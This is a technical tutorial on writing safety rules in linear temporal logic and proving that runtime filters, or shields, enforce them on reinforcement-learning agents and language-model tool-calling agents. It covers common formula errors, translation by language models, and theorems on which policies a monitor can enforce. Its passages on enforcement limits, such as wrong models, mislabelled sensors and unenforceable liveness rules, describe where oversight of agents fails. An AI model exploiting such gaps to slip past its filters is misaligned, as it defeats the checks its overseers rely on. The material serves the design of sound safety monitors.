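# Writing Safety Requirements in Temporal Logic and Proving That a Filter Enforces Them

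## What is being proved, and about what

A safety filter sits between an autonomous agent and its environment. It checks each action the agent proposes before it takes effect, and blocks or replaces actions that could lead to harm. For example, a vehicle driving towards a cliff might have the requirement "never crash". In linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events, this requirement is written G ¬crash, where G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". With a suitable filter, an engineer can prove that this formula stays true whatever the agent proposes. The proof is about a model, a simplified mathematical description of the vehicle and the road, so it applies to the real vehicle only to the extent that the model accurately describes them.

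The cliff example comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which uses it to show that a filter acts too late if it waits for signs of a fall. The car has to slow down long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet.

### The agent, the filter and the environment

The agent and the environment take turns. The agent observes the current state and picks an action, and then the environment moves to a new state. Much of the work on filters concerns reinforcement learning, where the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward that the environment returns at each step.

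A filter, which much of the literature calls a shield, can enter this loop at two points. A filter placed before the agent gives it a list of permitted actions to choose from. A filter placed after the agent lets permitted actions through and replaces forbidden ones with permitted ones. Placing the filter after the agent works even with a trained agent, which need not know that the filter exists. Placing it before the agent requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Several common algorithms have versions that do (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*). The choice makes little difference to the proof, since only permitted actions reach the environment in both arrangements.

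Safety alone is easy for a filter to guarantee. A filter that always holds the brake down keeps G ¬crash true but leaves the vehicle useless. The design goal is therefore to enforce the requirement while interfering only where the requirement makes it necessary.

An agent that could be proved safe would not need a filter, but an agent that performs well in tests can still be unsafe on some inputs. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 neural-network agents on each of two navigation tasks and examined the best performers. On the simpler task, moving a particle to a target past obstacles, the top five agents reached the target in 91 to 97 percent of runs and had no collisions in 100 random trials. The researchers then ran a verifier, a program that searches a network's whole range of inputs for one that triggers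 a forbidden output, and found such inputs for all five. None of the hundreds of agents they analysed was safe over the whole range.

When the same team compared five agents with and without a filter, the unfiltered agents collided at rates between 0.21 and 0.62 percent, and the rate with the filter was zero. So the problem is not confined to inputs that a verifier might find but no real run would produce. A hundred trials without a collision could not have ruled out rates this low. The drawbacks were that the filter overrode 5 to 11 percent of actions and, because it ran at every step, added a computing overhead of 31 to 40 times.

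Verifying the network directly is also NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in general, and Corsi and colleagues note that there is no clear way to do it for large language models. If verification finds the network unsafe, it does not supply a safe action to use instead. Penalising unsafe actions during training helps, but Könighofer and colleagues observe that it does not guarantee safety, even after training ends. A proof about a filter does not refer to the network, so it still holds after the agent is retrained or replaced.

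### States, actions, traces and labels

A state is everything the model records about the environment at one moment. Suppose the vehicle's model records its distance from the edge in metres and its speed in metres per step. An action is a choice the agent can make at a step, here "coast" or "brake". Coasting keeps the speed the same, and braking lowers it by one unless it is already zero. The vehicle then travels at its new speed for one step.

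A trace is the sequence of states and actions that one run of the system produces. The table shows a trace in which the agent coasts once and then brakes. The last row repeats forever because LTL formulas are about infinite traces.

| Step | Distance | Speed | Action | Propositions that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 | coast | moving |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | brake | moving, near, braking |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | brake | moving, near, braking |
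| 3 | 3 | 1 | brake | moving, near, braking |
| 4 onwards | 3 | 0 | brake | near, braking |

The entries in the last column are atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a single step. Here "near" means within six metres of the edge, and "crash" means a distance of zero or less. The labelling is the rule or sensor process that determines which propositions are true at each step. An LTL formula refers only to the propositions, so two traces with the same labels satisfy the same formulas even if they differ in other ways.

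The labelling is arithmetic on paper, but on a real vehicle it depends on a distance sensor and the software behind it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a Python library that computes filters and attaches them to standard learning software. The user has to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model, dropping whatever is irrelevant to safety and rounding continuous values where the model is coarser than the world. The proof assumes that this function is correct. If it is not, the filter checks the rule against the wrong state.

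### The syntax and meaning of LTL

The grammar of LTL fits on one line, with p standing for any atomic proposition:

φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

The symbol ∨ is "or", and "and" (∧) and "implies" (→) follow from ¬ and ∨ in the usual way. Two more temporal operators are abbreviations. F φ stands for true U φ, and G φ stands for ¬F ¬φ. A formula is true or false at a particular step of a trace, and by convention a trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. On the trace in the table:

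- **p** holds at step i if the labelling makes p true there. So "moving" holds at step 0 and "near" does not.
- **X φ** ("next") holds at step i if φ holds at step i + 1. X near is true at step 0, because the vehicle is near the edge at step 1.
- **F φ** ("eventually") holds at step i if φ holds at step i or at some later step. F ¬moving is true, since the vehicle stands still from step 4.
- **G φ** ("always") holds at step i if φ holds at step i and at every later step. G ¬crash is true. G moving is false, and step 4 is the counterexample.
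- **φ U ψ** ("until") holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j, with j at least i, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j. ¬braking U near is true: the vehicle does not brake at step 0, and it is near at step 1. moving U crash is false, because "until" requires its right-hand side to happen at some point and the crash never comes.

Operators can be nested. Alshiekh and colleagues, for example, build the formula G(r ∨ X g), which holds when, at every step, r is true now or g is true at the next step. A braking rule for the vehicle can have the same form. G(¬near ∨ X braking) means that whenever the vehicle is near the edge, it is braking one step later. The trace in the table satisfies this rule.

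If the agent also coasts at step 1 and brakes from step 2 onwards, the distances to the edge are 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0 metres. The vehicle obeys the braking rule throughout but still goes over the edge at step 4. At step 2 it is three metres from the edge at full speed. It has not crashed, so ¬crash is true, but no choice of actions can now prevent a crash. A filter for G ¬crash therefore has to refuse the second "coast", at step 1, which is two steps before the last step at which the vehicle is still on solid ground. The computation that produces the filter must find every state from which a crash is unavoidable.

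In the formula G ¬crash, the part after the G contains no temporal operator, so a single state is enough to judge it. An invariant is a condition p on single states that holds at every step of every trace, written G p. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) defines an invariant as a condition that is true in every accessible state, meaning every state that some sequence of steps can reach from the start. This definition replaces a question about infinitely many infinite traces with one about a set of states, which is why invariants are the natural target for a proof.

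Not every requirement has this shape. Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a 100-litre hot-water tank, where the agent opens and closes an inflow valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never run dry or overflow, which is the invariant G(level > 0 ∧ level < 100). To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds, but a single state in which the valve is closed doesn't show when it closed. Adding a counter to the state that records the seconds since the last switch solves this. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, notes that extra variables like this can turn any safety property into an invariant. A safety property is a requirement whose every violation is already certain after finitely many steps.

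### The form of the guarantee

The basic result about a filter is that every trace it permits satisfies the formula, provided the environment behaves as the model allows and the labelling is right. Later results refine this statement.

Let f be the labelling function. Alshiekh and colleagues require that, for any trace s₀a₀s₁a₁… that the environment, the filter and the learning agent can produce together, the labelled sequence (f(s₀), a₀)(f(s₁), a₁)… is one that the specification allows. They also require that the filter always leave at least one action available, since a filter that blocked everything would satisfy the first condition by halting the system. They assume nothing about the agent, which may be untrained, badly trained or trying to crash the car.

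The model of the environment has to include everything that could happen, but it does not have to predict what will happen, so the premise about the environment is weaker than it may sound. The tank's model allows any inflow between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open and any outflow between 0 and 1, and the proof covers every combination. If a pump delivers 3 litres per second, the tank can overflow without any error in the proof. The construction makes this dependence on the model explicit by treating the filter's task as a game against the environment, which the filter wins if the environment departs from the model. A violation of the formula can then occur only after such a departure, so a violation in the field is evidence that the model, or something else outside the proof, was wrong.

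The premise about labelling can also fail without being noticed. Suppose the vehicle is six metres from the edge at speed 3, but its sensor reads eight. From eight metres, coasting leads to five, where full braking still works, so the filter permits coasting. The vehicle actually arrives at three metres and goes over the edge.

Könighofer and colleagues write that the guarantees are "always relative to the world model". Existing filters typically assume knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics, which the abstract of *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "a requirement that is seldom met in practice". Pranger and Könighofer likewise say that the user still has to supply the model, although their library handles the rest. If a filter has a correct proof but its safety is still in doubt, its model and sensors are probably the first things to check.

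### Where the method comes from

The proof technique is older than the filters. Lamport (1977) used it in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* for programs whose concurrent processes can interleave in too many ways to test. In one example, one process inserts messages into a buffer with room for b messages, and another removes them. To prove that the number of messages always stays between 0 and b, Lamport attaches conditions to the points of the program, checks that they hold at the start, and checks that every possible step preserves them. In the same year, Pnueli brought temporal logic to computer science. Pnueli's framework has a set of states, a relation that gives each state's possible successors, and an initial state. Pnueli designed it for programs and remarked that it also covers programs that drive robots, provided time advances in discrete steps.

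Lamport and Pnueli asked whether a given program was correct. Supervisory control, a branch of control theory that arose in the 1980s, asked how to restrict an incorrect system. Ramadge and Wonham's survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) asks whether control can modify the set of possible event sequences so that they all have the desired property. Their supervisor watches events and can disable some of them, such as the start of a machine, but not others, such as a breakdown. The theory looks for the supervisor that forbids as little as possible, which is where the demand for permissiveness comes from. According to *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018), the theory's reception ranged from indifference to hostility. One reviewer for a leading journal wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering".

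The name "shield" comes from *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015), which addressed hardware designs too complex to verify. Its example is a traffic-light controller at a crossing of a highway and a farm road. However complex the controller is, the shield corrects its output only when both roads would get green, when an approaching emergency vehicle requires red on both, or when green would pass from one road to the other without a phase of red for both. Certifiers then need to examine only the shield or the procedure that generates it. In work that appeared in 2017 and 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to learning agents and added a model of the environment, which lets a filter act before a violation becomes unavoidable. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle models with billions of states, though real applications may require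 far more.

### The order of the work

The engineer first writes the requirement as a formula and checks that a filter can enforce it, since blocking actions can prevent a crash but cannot by itself make a vehicle arrive. The engineer then builds a model, computes the filter from it, and proves that every permitted step preserves the invariant. The basic proof assumes discrete steps and treats all possible moves of the environment alike, so it needs separate extensions for continuous motion and chance. It also relies on premises about the model and the labelling, which the engineer has to test on the running system. The same procedure can be used for language-model agents, whose actions are calls to software tools.

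## Write the requirement as a formula

If the formula differs from what the engineer meant, the proof that the filter enforces it still holds, but the filter enforces the wrong rule on every run. A workable order for writing the formula is to name the hazard, choose propositions that a program can observe, choose the temporal pattern, and then test the formula on traces that should pass and traces that should fail.

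### From a sentence to propositions

For the hot-water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues, overflowing and running dry are themselves hazards. The rule that the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds stands in for a requirement to limit valve wear, which builds up over many quick switches. Such substitutions are often sensible, but the proof will cover only the substitute, and someone has to justify the three-second figure separately.

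Each proposition needs a test that a program can run at every step. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) defines a proposition as a deterministic function of the current action, the recorded state and a fixed parameter such as a numeric bound. For a tank without a wear sensor, a program can test "the valve is open" but not "the valve is worn". Alshiekh and colleagues label the water level as below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, or above 99 litres. Treating the first and last labels as violations is slightly stricter, and therefore safer, than requiring a level between 0 and 100 litres.

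Badly chosen propositions are a common source of error. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 450 formulas that language models wrote for real software requirements. Faulty propositions were the second most frequent problem, with 29 cases. Some packed several conditions into one proposition. Others came in pairs, such as "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful", and nothing in the logic stops both from being true at once. Using one positive proposition and its negation avoids this. The tank's formula can use both "open" and "close" because these are actions, and the agent picks exactly one each second.

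### Patterns for common requirements

Most requirements follow a few patterns. In the 1990s Matthew Dwyer and colleagues studied 500 example specifications, and *A Verified Approach for Checking Real-Time Specification Patterns* (2013) reports that a small number of patterns covered 80 percent of them. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* lists formulas for each pattern, for the whole trace and for parts of it, such as the part after some event. The table gives the patterns most often needed for safety rules, some from that list and some built in the same way.

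| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never p | G ¬p |
| Never p while q | G(q → ¬p) |
| No p from q until r | G((q ∧ ¬r) → (¬p W r)) |
| p only after q | ¬p W q |
| p for at most 2 steps in a row | G ¬(p ∧ X p ∧ XX p) |
| p on at most 2 steps in the whole trace | G(p → X G(p → X G ¬p)) |
| Once p starts, it lasts at least 3 steps | G((¬p ∧ X p) → (XX p ∧ XXX p)) |

The formula φ W ψ, read "φ weak until ψ", abbreviates (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. It requires φ to hold until ψ happens, or forever if ψ never happens. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses W for the rule that a travel-booking agent may not book a trip before checking the distance. An agent that never checks and never books satisfies this rule, but it would violate the same rule written with the ordinary U, which requires the check to happen at some point.

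"Only after" is also ambiguous about whether p and q can start at the same step. The formula ¬p W q allows this. If q has to come strictly first, the formula is ¬p W (q ∧ ¬p).

"At most two" is even less precise. It can mean at most two steps in a row or at most two steps in total, and the bounded-existence pattern in the published list uses a third meaning, at most two separate episodes of any length. Suppose p is true at steps 0, 1 and 2 and never again. This trace breaks both "at most 2" rules in the table but satisfies the published pattern, because p has only one episode.

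### The water tank's formula

Alshiekh and colleagues write the tank's requirement as four conditions joined by "and":

```
  G(level > 0)
∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
```

The first two lines are "never p" patterns, with p standing for an empty or an overfull tank. The third line recognises a switch when the valve is open at one step and closed at the next. One step is one second. The step at which the valve first closes counts as the first second of the new setting, so the formula requires only two more. Adding XXXX close is an easy mistake that would turn three seconds into four. The fourth line is the same rule for opening.

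Short traces are enough to check the valve rules. In the table, the last setting repeats for ever.

| Valve setting at steps 0, 1, 2, … | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| open, open, close, close, close, open | passes | The valve stays closed for steps 2 to 4. |
| open, open, close, close, open | fails | The switch after step 1 requires a closed valve at step 4. |
| close, open | passes | The first setting lasts one second, but no switch in the trace began it. |

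The English sentence does not settle the case in the last row. If the valve had been closed all night, the trace is harmless. If an operator closed it a moment before the run began, the valve's behavior violates the three-second rule, but the formula cannot capture the violation because LTL formulas only refer to steps from 0 onwards. The engineer can require the valve to rest for three seconds before each start, or make the recent history part of the initial state.

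The rules also interact. Once a valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds, so opening it when the tank is nearly full can make an overflow unavoidable even though no rule has been broken yet. The filter has to account for this, but the formula doesn't need an extra clause.

### Errors and the traces that expose them

Test traces work best if someone writes them in plain words first and adds the labels afterwards. Each part of the formula needs at least one trace that only that part rejects.

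The simplest error is leaving out the G. Suppose the engineer writes the vehicle's braking rule as near → X braking. Without the G, the formula applies only at step 0. A vehicle that starts 9 metres from the edge at speed 3 and never brakes passes through distances of 9, 6, 3 and 0 metres. It is not near the edge at step 0, so the formula is true of this trace even though the trace ends in a crash. With the G, the same trace violates the formula at step 1.

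An implication is also true at every step where its condition is false. If no sensor ever sets "wet", a vehicle that coasts over the edge in heavy rain satisfies the rule G((near ∧ wet) → braking). Specialists call this vacuity. It is a familiar problem in model checking, where a program checks whether every trace of a model satisfies a formula. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the example of a rule that every request must receive an acknowledgement, which holds in any system that never sends a request. The usual test is to replace part of the formula and check again. Replacing "braking" with "false" turns the vehicle's rule into G ¬(near ∧ wet), and a model that satisfies this version never triggers the original rule. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the idea to work by Beer and colleagues in 2001 and reports that vacuity checks are now a standard step in commercial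 model checkers.

A related mistake is to write only the permission when the requirement also contains a prohibition. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allowed manual override of a control mode except under two conditions, e and h. GPT-5 mini produced a formula of the form G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X override), where a means that the mode is active. When e is true, the left side is false, so the formula accepts a trace in which override is available during e, which the requirement forbids. The missing part is G((e ∨ h) → ¬override). Six language models formalized this requirement correctly in only 17 percent of attempts.

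Confusing X with "eventually" produces a formula that is too strict. Suppose that the vehicle must come to a standstill after a stop signal, and the engineer writes G(stop → X ¬moving). If the signal arrives at speed 3 and the vehicle brakes at once, its speed at the following steps is 2, 1 and 0. This is the best the vehicle can do, and the formula rejects it. G(stop → F ¬moving) accepts it, but also accepts a vehicle that takes an hour to stop. What the engineer probably wants is a deadline:

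G(stop → (¬moving ∨ X ¬moving ∨ XX ¬moving ∨ XXX ¬moving))

The hardest error to catch is a hazard defined too narrowly. In the vehicle's model, "crash" means that the distance to the cliff edge is zero or less. If the vehicle hits a parked car two metres before the edge, "crash" stays false and G ¬crash stays true. Testing with labelled traces won't reveal this error, because the labels contain no parked cars. Someone who lists bad outcomes in plain words might include the collision, and would then find that no proposition describes it.

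### How often people get formulas wrong

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them heard a talk on robot planning. The talk's brief introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The team tested people in four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students on a university logic course wrote and answered questions, which helped the team find likely misconceptions. The later rounds measured how common those misconceptions were.

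| Participants | Wrong answers, English to LTL | Wrong answers, LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 47% | 24% |

Writing formulas, which a filter depends on, was harder than reading them. The most common writing error was a missing G, which appeared in at least one answer to every question. When reading formulas, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 treated U as the weak version.

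Four of the researchers' answers treated F as if it stopped at the first match. One of them, F(red ∧ X G ¬red), was meant to express that a red light is on in exactly one state. The formula is also true if the light goes on, off, on, and then off for good, because F can match the second "on". A correct version is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red). Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

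The exact rates probably do not carry over to engineering practice. The students all came from one course at one university, and participants answered abstract questions without a program to check what their formulas meant. The team also reworded some unclear questions before the researchers saw them, so experience does not explain the whole gap between 47 and 28 percent. On the other hand, the formulas were shorter than real specifications. A checking tool would not catch every mistake. Greenman and colleagues point out that the tool finds no counterexample if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way.

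### Translation by language models

Language models now score well above these rates, though on different questions. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested two large models and their own small translator, which runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. They counted an answer as correct only if a program confirmed it was equivalent to a reference formula, meaning that the same traces satisfy both.

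| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 678 instructions for a mobile robot | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| 599 commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| 1,992 sentences with nested formulas | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |

The small translator picks from fixed options instead of generating text, so its output is always a well-formed formula. This rules out syntax errors, but these were already rare. In their 450 formulas, Newcomb and Ochoa found two syntax errors and 32 cases of the most common fault, which was leaving out part of the requirement.

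Newcomb and Ochoa tested somewhat older models on 15 requirements from real software documents. First-attempt success rates ranged from 63 percent for GPT-5 mini to 83 percent for GPT-5.2. Length was a poor guide to difficulty. The models succeeded 87 percent of the time on a requirement with many propositions, but only 27 percent of the time on a short one under which the person who starts a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. They tended to formalise only the speaker's rule or only the listeners' rule. The models had trouble with permissions, exceptions and roles, which appear in many safety rules.

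Some of the errors in such tests are disagreements about what the English means. The robot instructions come from a dataset in *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and one of them tells the robot to avoid a region until it reaches a certain street "while" delivering an item. This can mean that avoiding the region and delivering the item are separate tasks, or that the delivery begins only after the robot reaches the street. The two readings give formulas that are not equivalent, and *ConformalNL2LTL* counts the first as correct and the second as wrong.

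A method from the same team has a guarantee on its rate of correct translations. It builds a formula one symbol at a time. For each symbol, it asks a language model the same question ten times and treats each answer's share as a rough measure of confidence. It keeps every answer whose share reaches a threshold. If only one is left, that symbol goes into the formula. If there are several, a second model answers too, and the method keeps only the answers both models support. If several still remain, a person chooses.

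The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that calibrates confidence scores on examples with known answers. The team used 200 sentences with known formulas. For each one they recorded the lowest share that either model gave to the correct symbol at any point in the formula. For a target of 95 percent, they set the threshold so that at least 191 of the 200 sentences reach it. The theorem then is

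P(formula is equivalent to the sentence) ≥ 1 − α

where 1 − α is the target. With targets of 95, 97 and 99 percent, the measured rates were 94.4, 96.8 and 99.2 percent. At the highest target, 4 percent of formulas needed a person's help, compared with 36.5 percent without the second model.

The probability is an average over new sentences from the same source as the 200 examples, and it assumes that the person chooses the correct symbol whenever it is offered. It does not apply to other kinds of sentence, or to a user who understands "while" differently from the people who prepared the examples. Nor does it measure whether the sentence was the right requirement. It is a much weaker guarantee than the proof about a filter, which covers every trace. At a target of 99 percent, one formula in a hundred may be wrong, and a filter that enforces that formula will enforce the wrong requirement on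 every run.

Testing on traces can catch some of the remaining errors. In Anand and colleagues' system, one language model writes the formulas and another writes example traces and marks each as compliant or not. An ordinary program compares the marks with what the formulas imply, and the models revise until they agree or reach a maximum number of rounds. Anand and colleagues describe agreement as some evidence that the formulas are right, but not proof. Two models can misread a sentence in the same way, so it makes sense for a person who knows the system to mark at least some of the traces.

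### Where LTL is too weak

A comparison with a fixed limit, such as level < 100, is a yes-or-no statement and fits into LTL. Rules that relate changing numbers to each other are harder. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, use a richer language in which comparisons take the place of propositions. The temporal operators keep their meaning, and a theory such as integer arithmetic determines which comparisons are true. In their example the environment chooses x at each step and the agent chooses y:

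G((x < 10 → X(y > 9)) ∧ (x ≥ 10 → y ≤ x))

Suppose x is 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10 over five steps, and the agent answers with y values of 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. The first four answers follow the rule. At the fifth step, y must be above 9 because the previous x was below 10, and at most 10 because the current x is 10. The only whole number that works is 10, so the agent's 11 breaks the rule.

Plain LTL can still check such a rule on a running system if the labelling evaluates each comparison as true or false. Xiao and colleagues do this with call counts and spending limits. But a filter has to plan ahead, which requires information about how the comparisons depend on each other. If "x < 10" and "x ≥ 10" were treated as unrelated propositions, the filter would prepare for steps at which both are true. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore translate the richer formula into LTL and add a formula that specifies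 which combinations of truth values are possible.

Data without a fixed range causes a similar problem. In Anand and colleagues' travel example, an agent that has checked the distance from Toronto to Chicago must not be allowed to book a trip from Toronto to Montreal on the strength of that check. Each route needs its own proposition, but nobody can list all the routes in advance. Their system fills in the route while the agent runs, and a separate solver checks conditions on values such as the booking class.

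Exact durations are awkward to express in LTL because it counts steps and has no clock. The tank's rule means three seconds only if a step lasts one second. If the controller ran ten times a second, each valve rule would need 29 conditions after the arrow instead of two. If a valve opened and closed between two steps, the trace would not record it. *A Verified Approach for Checking Real-Time Specification Patterns* extends the patterns with real-time delays and durations, and notes that this seemingly small addition greatly changes both what the patterns mean and how to check them. For continuous quantities, engineers often use signal temporal logic, which comes up later with continuous motion.

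Some requirements are about several traces at once, such as the requirement that an agent's public output must not depend on a secret. Suppose the secret and the output are each one bit. In trace A both are 1, and in trace B both are 0. A system that can produce only A and B leaks the secret, because its output always equals the secret. But A can also occur in a harmless system whose output is always 1, and B in a harmless system whose output is always 0. Any LTL formula that accepts both harmless systems must accept A and B, so it also accepts the leaking system. Logics such as HyperLTL solve this by quantifying over traces, so a formula can require any two traces with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs.

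## Check that a filter can enforce the formula

An engineer can write a formula that expresses exactly what they meant but that no filter can enforce. For example, G(pay → F confirm) requires that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. A filter can refuse a payment, but once it lets one through, it cannot guarantee a confirmation. The rule also never fails at a particular step, because the confirmation could always come later. The engineer should therefore find out what kind of requirement the formula expresses before building a model.

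### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

Lamport (1977) distinguished informally between safety properties, which rule out something bad, and liveness properties, which require something good to happen. Alpern and Schneider made the distinction exact in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a requirement as the set P of traces that satisfy it. A finite beginning of a trace is a bad prefix if no continuation of it is in P.

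- P is a **safety property** if every trace outside P has a bad prefix.
- P is a **liveness property** if it has no bad prefixes, so every finite beginning has some continuation in P.

| Requirement | Formula | Kind | Bad prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never crash | G ¬crash | safety | any beginning that contains a crash |
| Authenticate before access | ¬access W auth | safety | any beginning with an access and no earlier authentication |
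| A confirmation follows every payment | G(pay → F confirm) | liveness | none |
| Authenticate at some point, with no access until then | ¬access U auth | neither | the same as for "authenticate before access" |

The last formula combines the safety property ¬access W auth with the liveness property F auth. It is not a safety property, because an agent that never authenticates and never requests access violates it without producing a bad prefix. It is not a liveness property either, because it has bad prefixes.

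Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement splits in this way. Let S be the set of traces without a bad prefix for P, and let L contain the traces in P together with all traces that do have a bad prefix. The traces in both S and L are exactly those in P. S is a safety property by construction. L is a liveness property because any finite beginning either has a continuation in P or is a bad prefix, and in both cases it has a continuation in L. An engineer with a mixed requirement can therefore use the filter to enforce the safety part and try to achieve the rest another way, such as by training the agent.

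The definition of a bad prefix covers every continuation, including physically impossible ones. When the vehicle is three metres from the cliff at speed 3, its trace so far is not a bad prefix of G ¬crash, because the formula does not limit how the vehicle can move, and a trace in which it stops instantly would satisfy the formula. Showing that the crash is already unavoidable requires a model of the vehicle.

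### Why seeing only the past limits a filter to safety

Firewalls and operating-system access controls watch a program's steps and halt it before a step that would break a rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. The proof starts from what a monitor can observe:

1. It sees a single run, so each run must satisfy or violate the policy on its own. This excludes the rule against leaking a secret, which depends on comparing several runs.
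2. It does not see the future. If a run would be unacceptable if it ended now, the monitor has to reject it, even if a later step could repair it, because the program might stop before that step.
3. It has to reject a violating run after finitely many steps, since it never sees a complete infinite run.

Under these conditions, every violating run has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of a safety property. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

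The converse is false, because enforcement also requires the power to prevent the bad event, and some safety properties forbid events that no such monitor can prevent. Halting a program prevents its next step, but a vehicle can keep moving after its control software halts.

The same difference affects how rules combine. Schneider notes that monitors working in tandem enforce all their policies. This works because a halted program cannot violate any of them. Combining filters can fail for the water tank, because separate filters for the water level and the valve could require opposite settings. The tank therefore needs one filter for the whole formula.

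### What a filter gains by holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can do more than halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. An edit automaton can report to the program that an action succeeded while holding it in a buffer, then release the buffered actions once the whole sequence is acceptable.

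Suppose a program pays, browses and then confirms. The edit automaton holds back the first two actions and releases all three, in order, when the confirmation arrives. If the program never confirms, the automaton never releases the payment. In both cases the visible trace satisfies G(pay → F confirm), even though this formula does not express a safety property.

The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An infinite trace satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do, so on a trace that satisfies the property, the automaton can empty its buffer again and again. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties. It excludes the rule that each payment must eventually get its own confirmation. A program could produce pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2 and so on, so that every payment is confirmed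 but at least one is always outstanding. The automaton can then never release anything, so it blocks a program that obeys the rule.

Buffering also works only if the action can wait. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor cannot hold back an email until the reply to it arrives. In the payment example, if the confirmation comes from the bank, it will never arrive while the monitor is holding back the payment.

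An earlier report by the same team, *Edit Automata* (2003), therefore also considers monitors that must let each acceptable action through before handling the next. It recommends this stricter standard for interactive programs that need an action's return value before they can continue. Most tool calls by language-model agents work this way. For example, an agent needs search results before it can choose a flight. Fisman and Sudit's *Runtime Consultants* (2025) likewise notes that buffering or delaying actions is often infeasible in systems that continually react to their environment.

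Short delays can still help enforce a safety property. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a cruise-control example in which the filter holds an acceleration command from 1.0 seconds until 1.29 seconds, when the gap to the car ahead reaches 100 metres. The command is still useful a moment later, unlike a payment that a bank has to confirm.

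### The exact limit for tool calls

A theorem from July 2026 identifies what remains enforceable when a filter must decide before each irreversible action. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers agents that send emails or transfer money through software tools. A filter, which Ray calls a gate, sees the actions that have taken effect so far and the action the agent now proposes. It has to meet two conditions:

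- **Soundness:** whatever the agent proposes, the actions that take effect comply with the policy.
- **Transparency:** if the agent's proposals comply with the policy, the gate changes none of them at any step.

The theorem applies to any policy that at least one trace satisfies. A deterministic gate can enforce such a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate's type of memory is enough to recognise the policy's good prefixes, meaning the finite beginnings that are not bad. In Ray's model, this memory consists of a finite set of states, a fixed number of stored data values, and counters, such as one for each recipient of money.

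One direction of the proof constructs the gate. Suppose the policy is a safety property and an automaton recognises its good prefixes. The gate runs this automaton and blocks any action that would produce a bad prefix. A blocked action has no effect, so the automaton stays in its current state. No bad prefix takes effect, which is all that a safety property requires. If the agent complies with the policy, every prefix is good and the gate blocks nothing.

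For the other direction, suppose a gate enforces a policy that is not a safety property. Then some trace violates the policy but has no bad prefix. For the payment rule, one such trace is "pay" followed by "browse" forever. Suppose an agent proposes these actions one at a time. At each step, the history and the proposed action also begin a compliant trace, in which "confirm" comes next. Transparency requires the gate to allow the action in that trace. The gate is deterministic and receives the same input in both traces, so it allows the action in both. It therefore allows the entire violating trace, which contradicts soundness.

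The gate must also be able to recognise good prefixes. If we run it on every finite sequence of actions and reject a sequence at the first action the gate does not allow, the sequences that remain are exactly the good prefixes. The gate therefore needs enough memory to recognise them. For example, "Never send more replies than the number of messages received" is a safety property, but a gate with finitely many states cannot enforce it, because the difference between the two numbers can grow without limit.

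Ray's formal definition of soundness is too weak for this proof because it requires only that no bad prefix take effect. The payment rule has no bad prefixes, so a gate that allowed everything would count as enforcing it. The theorem holds if soundness also requires every infinite sequence of actions that takes effect to satisfy the policy. The two definitions agree for safety properties.

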